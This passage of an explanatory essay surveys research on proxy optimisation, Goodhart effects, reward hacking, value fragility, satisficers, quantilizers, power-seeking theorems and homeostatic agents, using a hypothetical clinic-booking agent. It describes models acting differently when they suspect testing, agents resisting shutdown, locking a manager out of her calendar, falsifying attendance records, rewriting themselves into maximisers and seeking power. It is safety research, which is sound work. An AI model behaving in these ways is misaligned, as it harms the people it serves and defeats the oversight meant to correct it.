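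The shifts seem to have limits. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that models under pressure moved away from pleasure and exploration and towards security and achieving goals, but that some values were hard to redirect. All its figures depend on an AI model's judgement of the answers, although the researchers checked those judgements against human ones.

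### Why a good record in familiar settings isn't enough

During the maze network's training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. The network might have been pursuing the cheese, the corner, or both, with its choice depending on distance. All three explanations would have predicted its behaviour during training about equally well, so more of the same mazes could not have shown which was right.

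The clinic has the same problem. Suppose the maximiser account and the bundle account each give a 95% chance to every one of the agent's next 1,000 ordinary bookings, and the agent makes them all. Both accounts have predicted well, but the bookings give the clinic no reason to favour one over the other. Now suppose that, on the Tuesday with eight empty slots, the maximiser account gives a 90% chance that the agent will invite healthy patients and the bundle account gives 30%. If the agent invites them, the odds in favour of the maximiser account triple.

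Cases like this also become more likely as an agent improves. The agent may not have known that healthy patients would accept invitations until it learned to search the full patient list. A long record of good behaviour from before then shows only how it chose among the options it had at the time.

Behaviour is also too easy to explain afterwards. Shah showed that any series of choices fits some utility function, and a bundle of drives can fit anything too if the observer can invent a new trigger for every surprise. Observers therefore have to make their predictions before they see the behaviour. Mini and colleagues did this by testing their three distances on held-out mazes. But those mazes were of the same kind as the rest, so we can't use the 82.4% to predict what the network would do in a maze with two pieces of cheese.

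Staging an unfamiliar situation can help, as long as the agent doesn't take the staging as a cue. In some transcripts, Menon and colleagues saw signs that models suspected they were being tested. If the clinic's agent notices that the eight empty slots are fake, it may not show the same restraint when the slots are real.

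## When optimising an incomplete set of goals destroys what it leaves out

An agent's goals can leave out something people care about, whether it has one drive or twenty. Often this does no harm. A chess program's goal doesn't include the houseplants next to the computer, for example, but playing chess doesn't damage them. The harm comes when the omitted thing uses resources that the agent could spend on its own goals.

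### A model with shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system, and can tell it about only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise a proxy score based only on those attributes, and in the long run the score gets as high as resources allow. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot does this.

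Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of their four values can't add up to more than 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and space on the page. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. True value rises at first, then levels off and falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible true value is 20, with 5 of each. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which gives a true value of about 14.1.

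Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle down, every unlisted attribute ends up as low as possible. Suppose the website still had a little diversity left. Even a robot indifferent to diversity could raise its score by removing some of it and using the space for something that earns revenue, so the score wasn't yet at its maximum.

The result may still be acceptable, because diversity might matter little or the site's owners might be unable to lose much of it. Showing that the outcome is bad requires further conditions.

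### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which true value falls without limit. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be *compact*, which roughly means that it has an edge in every direction and includes the edge. The second is that some unlisted attribute can fall far enough for this to happen. The result does not depend on the robot's method or on which attributes are listed, as long as the list is incomplete. The compactness condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, where each further gain in a listed attribute is worth less but still requires giving up a lot of other attributes.

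Suppose the clinic's agent can hire temporary staff on credit. The slots filled by *h* hours of temporary work are worth 10√*h* points to the clinic, and the debt from each hour takes away 1 point. The clinic does best with 25 hours, when it gains 50 points and loses 25. It breaks even at 100 hours and is 200 points down at 400. An agent whose only goal is to fill slots keeps hiring, so if the bank lends without limit, the clinic's loss can grow without limit. If the bank refuses to pay for more than 100 hours, the agent must stop there, and the clinic is no worse off than before it hired anyone.

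*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 manuscript by Neth forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Neth imagines a world where true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and resources allow about 3.32 of each, or 4.25 of one and none of the other. If people start with 3 of each and a robot maximises happiness alone, their total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't by itself explain why maximising a proxy makes things worse.

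Compactness is too strong a condition because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the same totals of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1, without changing their order. Compactness then fails, but people would still prefer the same worlds as before, and a robot that maximised happiness would still produce the same outcome.

He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best possible world has at least one unlisted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the unlisted attributes to their minimum, so it can't produce a best possible world, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* holds when some unlisted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually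 leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Actual Balance requires only that people can rank worlds as better or worse, without putting exact numbers on them.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states that gains elsewhere would not make up for losing the attribute. Its advantage is that people can ask whether it holds in a particular case. The clinic's manager, for example, could ask whether any improvement in everything else would make up for having no follow-up care at all. Neither condition indicates how soon things will get worse, and Neth accepts that his results concern only the long run.

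### Dividing twelve staff hours

Suppose the clinic's staff have twelve hours a day to divide among four goals: filling slots, shortening waits, keeping records accurate and arranging follow-up care. Each goal earns points equal to the square root of the hours it gets, so one hour earns 1 point and four hours earn 2. True value is the sum of these points. The clinic achieves the most by spending three hours on each goal, which earns 4 × √3, or about 6.93 points.

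Each added goal raises the score. An agent that cares only about filled slots puts all twelve hours into them and scores √12, or 3.46 points. An agent with two of the four goals would score 4.90. An agent with every goal except follow-ups gives the other three four hours each and scores 6.

Now suppose that all four ends are indispensable. For example, a short wait and a perfect record do little for a patient whose abnormal test result nobody follows up. True value is then the *geometric mean* of the hours, which is the fourth root of their product. The even split is worth 3. The one-goal agent and the three-goal agent both score 0, because each gives zero hours to at least one end.

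The clinic may see something quite different before it reaches these final results. Suppose each goal starts with one hour and the other eight hours are idle. The agent uses up the idle hours before it takes any from the goals its objective leaves out.

| Agent's goals | True value | At the start | Idle hours used up | All hours taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled slots only | Sum of square roots | 4 | 6 | 3.46 |
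| All except follow-ups | Sum of square roots | 4 | 6.74 | 6 |
| Filled slots only | Geometric mean | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| All except follow-ups | Geometric mean | 1 | 2.65 | 0 |

The clinic improves at first in every row, and most with the three-goal agent. If the ends are indispensable, that agent's results look best just before it starts to take away the last hour spent on follow-ups.

A larger bundle of goals therefore helps when gains on the other goals can make up for the missing one, and fails when nothing can. This holds whether or not the agent weighs its goals on a single scale. If three drives could each block a choice, the agent would still take the last hour from follow-ups, because that would set back none of the three.

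Real ends probably have some parts that are essential and others that are not. The clinic, for example, could survive without short waits but not without follow-up care. If so, an agent with two goals might do less damage than one with three, depending on which goals each has.

### Changing the goals along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the model prevent the damage. In the simplest one, the robot leaves everything unlisted unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain. With this change, the three-goal agent at the clinic would use up the idle hours and stop at 6.74 points. But the robot has to know what to leave alone, and people gave it an incomplete list because they couldn't write everything down.

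People could also revise the list at regular intervals or turn the robot off, but that alone guarantees nothing. The robot might wreck something unlisted for a tiny gain in its score before anyone could react, so the safest choice would be to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot wastes nothing and gives up an unlisted attribute only to get more of a listed one. People can then list the attributes where a little more resource would currently add the most value. Small gains in the score will then make people better off, as long as they revise the list before the robot has changed the world too much.

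Combining the two methods works best. At each step, people list only the attribute where extra resources would do the most good and the one where they would do the least, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state. Here is how it would go at the clinic, with the square-root formula and a starting point that favours filled slots:

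| Goals on the list | Slots | Waits | Records | Follow-ups | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Slots and follow-ups | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6.47 |
| Slots and waits | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6.70 |
| Records and follow-ups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6.93 |

The agent never has more than two goals at once, yet it reaches the even split.

Neth objects that this requires someone to know, at every step, how much an extra hour would benefit each goal. The clinic would have little need for a proxy if it could measure that.

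He suggests a less demanding method, which is to use the best proxy available until things start getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. This may not reach the best state, and things might get worse from the start. But people don't have to measure every end, because they only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be difficult, since the harm from missed follow-ups may take months to appear, and a flu outbreak could make things worse at the clinic while the agent was doing a good job. The method also fails if the agent resists being turned off.

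The clinic could instead pay to measure what it has left out. Neth compares the cost of measuring with the value people lose by maximising the proxy. With the square-root formula, replacing the three-goal proxy with the clinic's true objective would be worth up to 0.93 points. If the ends are indispensable, it would be worth up to 3 points, which is everything the clinic can achieve.

### Why true reward rises before it falls

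At the clinic, true value rises while there are idle hours and can fall once the agent has to take hours from something else. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of a similar pattern, which also covers proxies that leave nothing out but differ from the true reward in some other way.

An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points the agent can reach form a solid with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the agent earns more reward the further it gets in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, with an angle between them.

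Someone in a walled field wants to get as far north as possible, but their compass is faulty, so they walk 60 degrees east of north. Every 10 metres takes them 5 metres north. Then a wall running from north-west to south-east blocks their way. They follow it south-east, because that takes them further in the direction they think is north. Every 10 metres along the wall takes them 2.6 metres in that direction, but also 7.1 metres south.

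An agent in the middle of the solid is like the walker in the open field. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction improves both. When the agent reaches a side of the solid it has to turn, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The solid usually has many sides, so the agent may face this risk many times. A smaller angle makes the risk lower. If the compass had been wrong by only 30 degrees, the walker would have turned north-west at the wall and kept getting further north.

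To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the optimisation pressure. The pattern was therefore fairly common in these experiments, but designers don't choose rewards at random, so we can't infer from this figure how common it is in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found a similar curve in language models, as Karwowski and colleagues note, and it was less pronounced when the learned reward came from a larger model or one trained on more data.

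The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Designers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They track how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance it moves, and stop when this falls below sin θ times what it would gain with nothing in the way. In the open field, the walker gains 1 metre in the compass's direction for each metre walked, and along the wall 0.26 metres. If the walker knows the compass is wrong by at most 60 degrees, the threshold is sin 60°, or 0.87, so the walker should stop at the wall.

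The sine comes from the worst case. If a step is at an angle φ to the compass's direction, and true north may be up to θ away on the other side of that direction, the step is certain not to take the walker south only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. This is equivalent to cos φ, the walker's gain per metre, being at least sin θ.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents the true reward from falling, and it did so in all their experiments. But it often stops optimisation too early. The walker whose compass is wrong by 30 degrees would also have to stop at the wall, since 0.26 is less than sin 30°. Going on would have taken them further north, but they couldn't know that, because the error might have been in the other direction. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also no longer holds if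 designers underestimate the angle. The rule therefore makes most sense when a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

### When a score covers only part of the work

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. A receptionist paid a bonus for each filled appointment slot would probably spend less time on records.

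Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI systems. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns on each. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, it may partly share its developers' goals. A number λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the agent responds to its score as opposed to those goals. If an aspect's true weight is *w* and its weight in the score is *r*, the agent gives it a weight of

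λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

An aspect the score doesn't cover gets only (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will then put less effort into such aspects than its developers would want.

But it matters a great deal how far the agent underweights the missing end. Suppose the clinic's score covers everything except follow-ups, every weight is 1, and returns follow the square-root formula. If λ is 0.5, follow-ups get 55 minutes instead of three hours, and true value is 6.73, only 3% below the maximum. If λ is 0.9, they get less than three minutes, and true value is 6.19. A little concern for follow-ups is most valuable if the ends are indispensable, which is also when leaving follow-ups out does the most harm. In that case, the same two divisions of the day are worth 2.61 and 1.26, compared with 0 for an agent that ignored follow-ups.

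Wang and Huang also use the model to predict which aspects an agent will overdo. They suggest that a language model will become sycophantic if its score gives more weight to pleasing users than its developers really do. That is plausible, but one of their formal claims goes too far. They say that when returns are the same for every aspect, the agent puts too much effort into any aspect with a higher weight in the score than its true weight. Whether it does so also depends on how that aspect's weight compares with the others. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the clinic's score counts filled slots five times, short waits twice, records once and follow-ups not at all. Although the score overweights short waits, they get only 2.16 hours, less than the ideal three, because filled slots take 8.64.

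Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as developers give agents more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and each pair of tools may too, since an agent can use both correctly but combine them badly. If every pair matters, ten tools produce 55 things to check and a hundred produce 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang conclude that coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the number of pairs. They suggest testing this by giving the same model different numbers of tools, but don't report doing so. The count also treats all pairs as equally important, although a team could check the dangerous ones first.

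A single overall score for the agent's work can avoid the problem if it depends on all the ends that matter. Wang and Huang argue that one number controls only one aspect of quality, but this can't be right in general. The clinic's true value is also one number, and an agent that maximised it would divide the hours evenly. The difficulty is finding an evaluator who notices when follow-ups suffer.

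The model also assumes that the agent behaves as if it maximised one weighted sum. If the agent has a bundle of drives whose relative strength depends on the setting, there is no single λ, and a value measured in one setting could give developers a poor prediction in another.

### Whether slightly wrong values become worthless

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. He argues that leaving out any one of several values could be enough to cause this, though he doesn't think every omission would. His examples include a future without novelty, a mind that seeks the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without ever doing either, and a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't sure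 the last of these is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent agent would have no reason to care about what its goals left out, even if it noticed the omission. For example, an agent without human boredom would try new things only while this helped it find better options, and would then repeat the best one. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to make them that way.

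Applied to the clinic, Yudkowsky's claim is that some human values are indispensable, as every end is when value is a geometric mean. That seems right for consciousness, since it is hard to think of anything that would make up for its absence. But the clinic also shows that "slightly wrong" can mean very different things. Suppose the agent has all four indispensable ends but maximises a version of the geometric mean that counts filled slots double. It gives filled slots 4.8 hours and each of the other ends 2.4. True value falls only from 3 to 2.85, even though the agent has optimised its own formula perfectly. Leaving out follow-ups would have reduced it to 0. Carlsmith, in a 2024 essay on this argument, likewise cites Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of slight difference.

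Carlsmith also gives the closest thing he has seen to a general argument, which relies on the extremal kind of proxy failure. Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones on familiar options, but a powerful search goes beyond those options. If the agreement breaks down completely there, the best option by the slightly wrong values is, on average, no better by the right ones than an option picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value.

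The clinic calculation leaves out this danger because its only options are ways of dividing twelve hours. A real agent might discover that it could send every patient an automated message and count that as follow-up care. Until then, its idea of follow-up care might have matched the clinic's perfectly.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight. Someone would have to explain when and why agreement between different values breaks down, and agreement can weaken without disappearing. He also asks what the argument would imply about people. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live a simulated life inside a machine. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians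 would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If any difference in values makes an agent a threat, then someone whose values change slightly after reading a book becomes a threat to everything they used to value.

Few people would accept that. One possible answer is that people would come to agree if they thought about their values long enough. Carlsmith points out that this prediction is convenient and that nobody has yet defended it. He does think a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values can differ somewhat without losing everything of value. Knowing how far people's values can differ in this way might help researchers judge how much error they can tolerate in an AI system.

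He also thinks much of the danger depends on assuming that an agent gains complete control and then optimises as hard as it can. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and their need for one another prevent any of them from rearranging everything. Similarly, the agent at the clinic can take hours from follow-up care only if it controls the nurses' time.

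This is limited comfort if AI systems become powerful enough to upset the balance. Having several of them wouldn't solve the problem, since each might pursue something people don't value, such as staples or thumbtacks. Carlsmith concludes that people need at least enough power of their own to protect what they care about. He also suggests that people's selfish desires may level off once they have plenty, which would leave resources for other things, and asks whether developers could give AI systems values that level off in the same way.

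## Whether an agent that aims for "enough" is safer

One way to make an agent settle for enough is to give it values that level off, as Carlsmith suggests. Another is to let it stop looking once it finds an acceptable option. The two lead to different behaviour when the agent is unsure what its actions will do.

### Stopping early and capping the score

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described how people and animals settle for an option that is good enough, because they rarely have the time or information to find the best one. He called this *satisficing*. A satisficer sets a threshold and accepts any option that scores above it. A *capped objective* gives no extra score past a certain amount, but an agent that maximises one still looks for the highest score it can get.

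Suppose the clinic needs 40 filled slots next week and its agent has three plans. A plan that fails fills no slots at all.

| Plan | Chance of success | Slots filled if it succeeds | Expected slots | Expected slots, counting at most 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the usual reminders | 99% | 40 | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| Telephone every patient as well | 99.9% | 40 | 39.96 | 39.96 |
| Drop the usual bookings and bid for a factory's staff check-ups | 10% | 400 | 40 | 4 |

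An ordinary maximiser bids for the factory contract. An agent that maximises the capped count phones every patient. A satisficer with a threshold of 36 expected slots accepts any of the three options, and the threshold doesn't determine which one it chooses.

The cap removes the reason to fill a 41st slot, but the agent still has a reason to make the first 40 more certain. If a second round of calls raised the chance of success to 99.99%, it would add 0.036 expected slots, so the agent would make them. Deducting 0.1 slots for each round would stop the agent after the first, which adds 0.36. But this brings back the problem of incomplete goals, because designers would also need a deduction for every other way of making success slightly more certain, such as locking the manager out of the calendar so that she can't cancel anything.

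The satisficer doesn't pursue certainty in this way. But its threshold applies to the average outcome, so it can accept the factory bid, with its 90% chance of an empty clinic.

### Why a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong argues that a satisficer would also tolerate changes to itself. If it can rewrite its own software, it can easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximiser of the same objective. A maximiser will do at least as well on that objective, on average, as a satisficer, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's best plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it can rewrite itself and leave the plan to the maximiser.

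BruceyB, a reader of Armstrong's post, described a case where a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally is a satisficer on a game show who wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because that meets her threshold, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for 10, which makes its expected total 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

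She could also reach it without any rewriting, by deciding in advance to refuse the 9. Armstrong answers that a satisficer who picks whole strategies like this would already behave as a maximiser, at least in many situations.

A satisficer that is comfortably above its threshold has no need to change but, more worryingly, it also has no reason to avoid changing. It might also build a separate maximiser to do some job, and that maximiser could carry on after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

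The capped maximiser does have a reason to refuse to become an ordinary maximiser. If the clinic's capped agent made that change, its successor would bid for the factory contract, which is worth only 4 by the capped count. The agent would protect its cap for the same reason Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched to checkers. But it already maximises the capped count, so keeping the cap doesn't stop it from chasing certainty.

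Armstrong's later paper *Creating a satisficer* (2015) sketches a safer satisficer, which would give little help to an agent maximising the satisficer's objective and put up little resistance to one minimising it. One agent designs the satisficer, and a second can veto the design. The designer wants to lower some further quantity *v* and the second agent wants to raise it, but the designer doesn't know what *v* is. The second agent will veto any design that lowers *v*. Since *v* could be almost anything, the only design that gets through should be one that reaches its goal while changing little else.

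A reader objected that if none of the candidates for *v* resembled human values, a design might leave nearly every such quantity unchanged and still destroy what people value, for instance by lobotomising everyone. Armstrong replied that this would count as a large change, because people could no longer oppose what came next and *v* would be much easier to raise or lower. His reply depends on the second agent's ability to foresee such consequences.

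### Power without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that several decision rules, including satisficing, tend to favour options that keep more possibilities open.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximiser goes right in the four arrangements where a fruit is worth the most. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two arrangements where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time, which means no arrangement makes it more likely to die than to survive.

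Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing what the agent values can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. When the second set contains several copies of the first (for example, two outcomes where the agent gets a fruit, compared with one where it dies), most ways of reassigning the values among outcomes favour the larger set. Staying alive and holding resources usually keep more outcomes within reach, so the result suggests that retargetable agents tend to seek power.

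But the result also covers an agent that picks its final outcome purely at random, and one that tries to get the worst outcome. Neither aims for power in particular. If they are dangerous, it is because they can bring about whatever outcome they pick. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish driving to a randomly chosen destination from turning the steering wheel at random. They expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever treasures its reward favours, while an algorithm that explores the whole level can be redirected to treasures further on.

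The theorem counts all the ways of rearranging an agent's values, but training may favour some of them heavily. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and that the result isn't concerning if the agent shares human interests. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). So the result gives no estimate of how dangerous a satisficer would be, but it removes one reason for assuming that a satisficer is harmless.

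### One drive that never has enough

Many human drives are satiable, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, another of their book's online companions, that a bundle containing such drives can still be insatiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile canisters of it. Most people would nevertheless go on improving the world for a long time if they kept finding easy ways to do it, so a person with both preferences is insatiable as a whole.

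Suppose the clinic's agent has a drive to tidy records and another to answer messages, and each is satisfied by two staff hours a day. Its drive to fill slots has no limit. If the agent satisfies the two limited drives first, its hours go like this:

| Staff hours available | Records | Messages | Filling slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 2 | 1,196 |

The unlimited drive's share rises from 67% to 99.7%. Diminishing returns wouldn't change the division, because once the other two drives are satisfied, no other drive uses the remaining hours.

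Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a messy mixture of drives is more likely to include an insatiable one. If each drive independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, an agent with 20 drives would have a 64% chance of having at least one insatiable drive. However, a larger bundle may also be more likely to include things people care about.

They also argue that an AI could use endless resources on a goal that isn't open-ended. An AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint it. A capped maximiser likewise keeps working to become more certain that it has met its target, though on a smaller scale. A satisficer might stop checking once it was 99% sure the car was red, but that wouldn't help if another of its drives had no limit.

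In their view, even an AI that could be fully satisfied might be a threat. Satisfying it might take a whole solar system, and it would start with the Earth. It might also see people as dangerous because they could build a rival AI.

The argument about drives is sound, but it covers only what an agent would do with resources it already has or can take freely. The agent in the table wants all 1,200 hours. Whether it would take them from other clinics depends on the risk and on any aversion to taking things without permission, as Carlsmith argued. Such an aversion can apply every time the agent considers a plan that involves taking something without permission, unlike a drive that the agent satisfies and then stops acting on.

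### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit how far an agent's search can take it from ordinary behaviour. Her paper, which MIRI announced in November 2015, calls such an agent a *quantilizer*. It works in three steps:

1. Start with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of choosing, such as what a competent receptionist would do.
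2. Rank the plans by the agent's objective, and keep the top fraction *q* of the probability.
3. Choose at random among those plans, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When *q* = 1, the agent imitates the receptionist. As *q* approaches 0, it moves toward choosing the best plan the receptionist might ever have tried.

Since the quantilizer keeps only a fraction *q* of the probability, any plan it keeps becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Write D(a) for the base probability of plan *a*, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability and c(a) for the harm the plan does. Then, as long as c(a) is never negative,

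Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

So the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what the base behaviour would cause. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to measure.

Suppose a receptionist is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for the week. One of them, the highest-scoring, involves falsifying attendance records, which would cost the clinic £10,000. The receptionist's expected cost is therefore £10. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so even if nobody has told it that false records are bad, it falsifies them only 1% of the time, at an expected cost of £100. A maximiser falsifies them every time and costs the clinic £10,000.

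Taylor also proved that no other rule scores higher on the objective under the same limit on how much more likely any plan can become. This is because, as *When to use quantilization* explains, the agent does best by making the top plans as likely as the limit allows and never choosing the rest.

The guarantee limits risk only relative to the base behaviour, so a tenfold increase may be acceptable when the original risk is tiny but not when it is moderate. The base also has to describe plans of the right length. If the agent makes ten decisions and quantilizes each one separately with *q* = 0.1, a particular sequence could become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the receptionist. The whole plan might then be one that no receptionist would ever carry out, even though each step would look fairly ordinary.

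A quantilizer is also limited in what it can achieve, hence the phrase "limited optimization" in Taylor's title. If only one receptionist in a million would think of a plan that solves a hard problem, the agent needs a *q* of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows a million times the usual harm.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers, but the version they analyse gives every available outcome the same base probability. That is a poor model of a receptionist, who would almost never take over another clinic or build a maximiser. A base distribution drawn from people's behaviour makes such plans rare, and the guarantee means the quantilizer can't make them much more common, whereas a plain satisficer has no such protection.

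### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, tries to replace the objective an agent would maximize with *aspirations*, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall within. For example, an AI managing the climate might have to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Many plans would usually meet such a goal, so the agent can use separate safety criteria to choose among them.

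A satisficer stops early, but it still has a scale on which more is better. SatisfIA rejects satisficing because trying to raise a score leaves the agent exposed to Goodhart's law. By contrast, an agent that aims to fill 38 to 42 slots doesn't regard 42 as better than 38.

The simplest design in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* chooses plans so that the expected value of some quantity equals a target. To get an expected 40 filled slots, the clinic's agent could toss a coin between a plan that fills 36 and one that fills 44. It could also bid for the factory contract, because a 10% chance of filling 400 slots also gives an expected 40. A plan can therefore meet the target without being sensible, so the safety criteria have to rule out the bid, perhaps by penalising plans whose results vary widely.

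This moves much of the difficulty into those criteria. An agent that searched every plan for the one with the best safety score would be maximising another proxy, and it might find plans that the criteria wrongly rated as safe. A range doesn't prevent cheating either. If only 35 patients attend, the agent can bring the total to 38 by logging three missed visits as attended. But a modest range gives the agent less need to cheat, since honest plans will often reach it.

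### Keeping several needs in balance

An animal's body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within limits, a process called *homeostasis*. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) argues that AI systems should have similar needs. Too much water harms the body, as too little does, so a homeostatic goal gives an agent a reason both to stop and to correct an excess. A capped objective gives it a reason only to stop. Suppose the clinic's nurses can safely see 30 patients a day. An agent whose objective is capped at 30 patients has no reason to act if 60 turn up, but a homeostatic agent would try to bring the number back down.

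An agent with several such needs should also avoid neglecting one to perfect another, if its discomfort grows faster the further a need is from its target. For needs without an upper limit, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns, which also favour balance.

A homeostatic goal still gives an agent a reason to seek more certainty that it will meet its target. An agent that aims for exactly 30 patients a day could try to control everything that might disturb the number. Designers can reduce this incentive by penalizing only deviations outside a range around the target, though the agent would still have some reason to make leaving that range less likely.

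### What happened when language models had to balance needs

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can keep needs in balance when told to. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and four text-only tasks. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the current levels, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two numbers. The rewards for each objective appeared separately, so success on one could not hide neglect of another.

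In one task, the model harvested potatoes that regrew faster when more remained. Haiku tended to take too many, and GPT-4o mini too few. In one run, GPT-4o mini was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 at the end, with the stock at its maximum of 20. By the task's formula, it could have taken 5 every time without the stock falling.

Both models mostly kept a single level near its target despite random changes. They had much more trouble with two levels, although the two were independent and the model could choose any amount for each. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb until it was more than 200 units too high. In another, it began adding more at nearly every turn, and by step 99 one level was 10,984 units above its target of 100, while the other was 6 below its target.

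In the last task, the model had up to ten units per step to divide between two totals with diminishing returns. In one run, Haiku started with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. On the last step, its ten units earned about 0.9 points, but they would have earned 6.3 if it had given them to the second total. Explicit instructions that balance was beneficial improved results, but some runs still failed.

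These failures resemble runaway optimisers less than Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, because the models scored badly. At step 99 of the accelerating run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost nearly 110,000 for far exceeding the target. It also wasn't maximising consumption efficiently. The amount had no limit, so an efficient maximiser would have consumed a huge amount at once, but the model mostly increased its consumption by five units at a time, from 310 to 315 to 320 to 325.

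That pattern better fits another of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's explanations, that the models were continuing the sequence of their own past answers. Arike and colleagues suspected something similar in their investment simulation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may have added the models' objectives together in a way that favours extremes, or that long repetition shifts a model's internal state. They don't claim to have found the mechanism.

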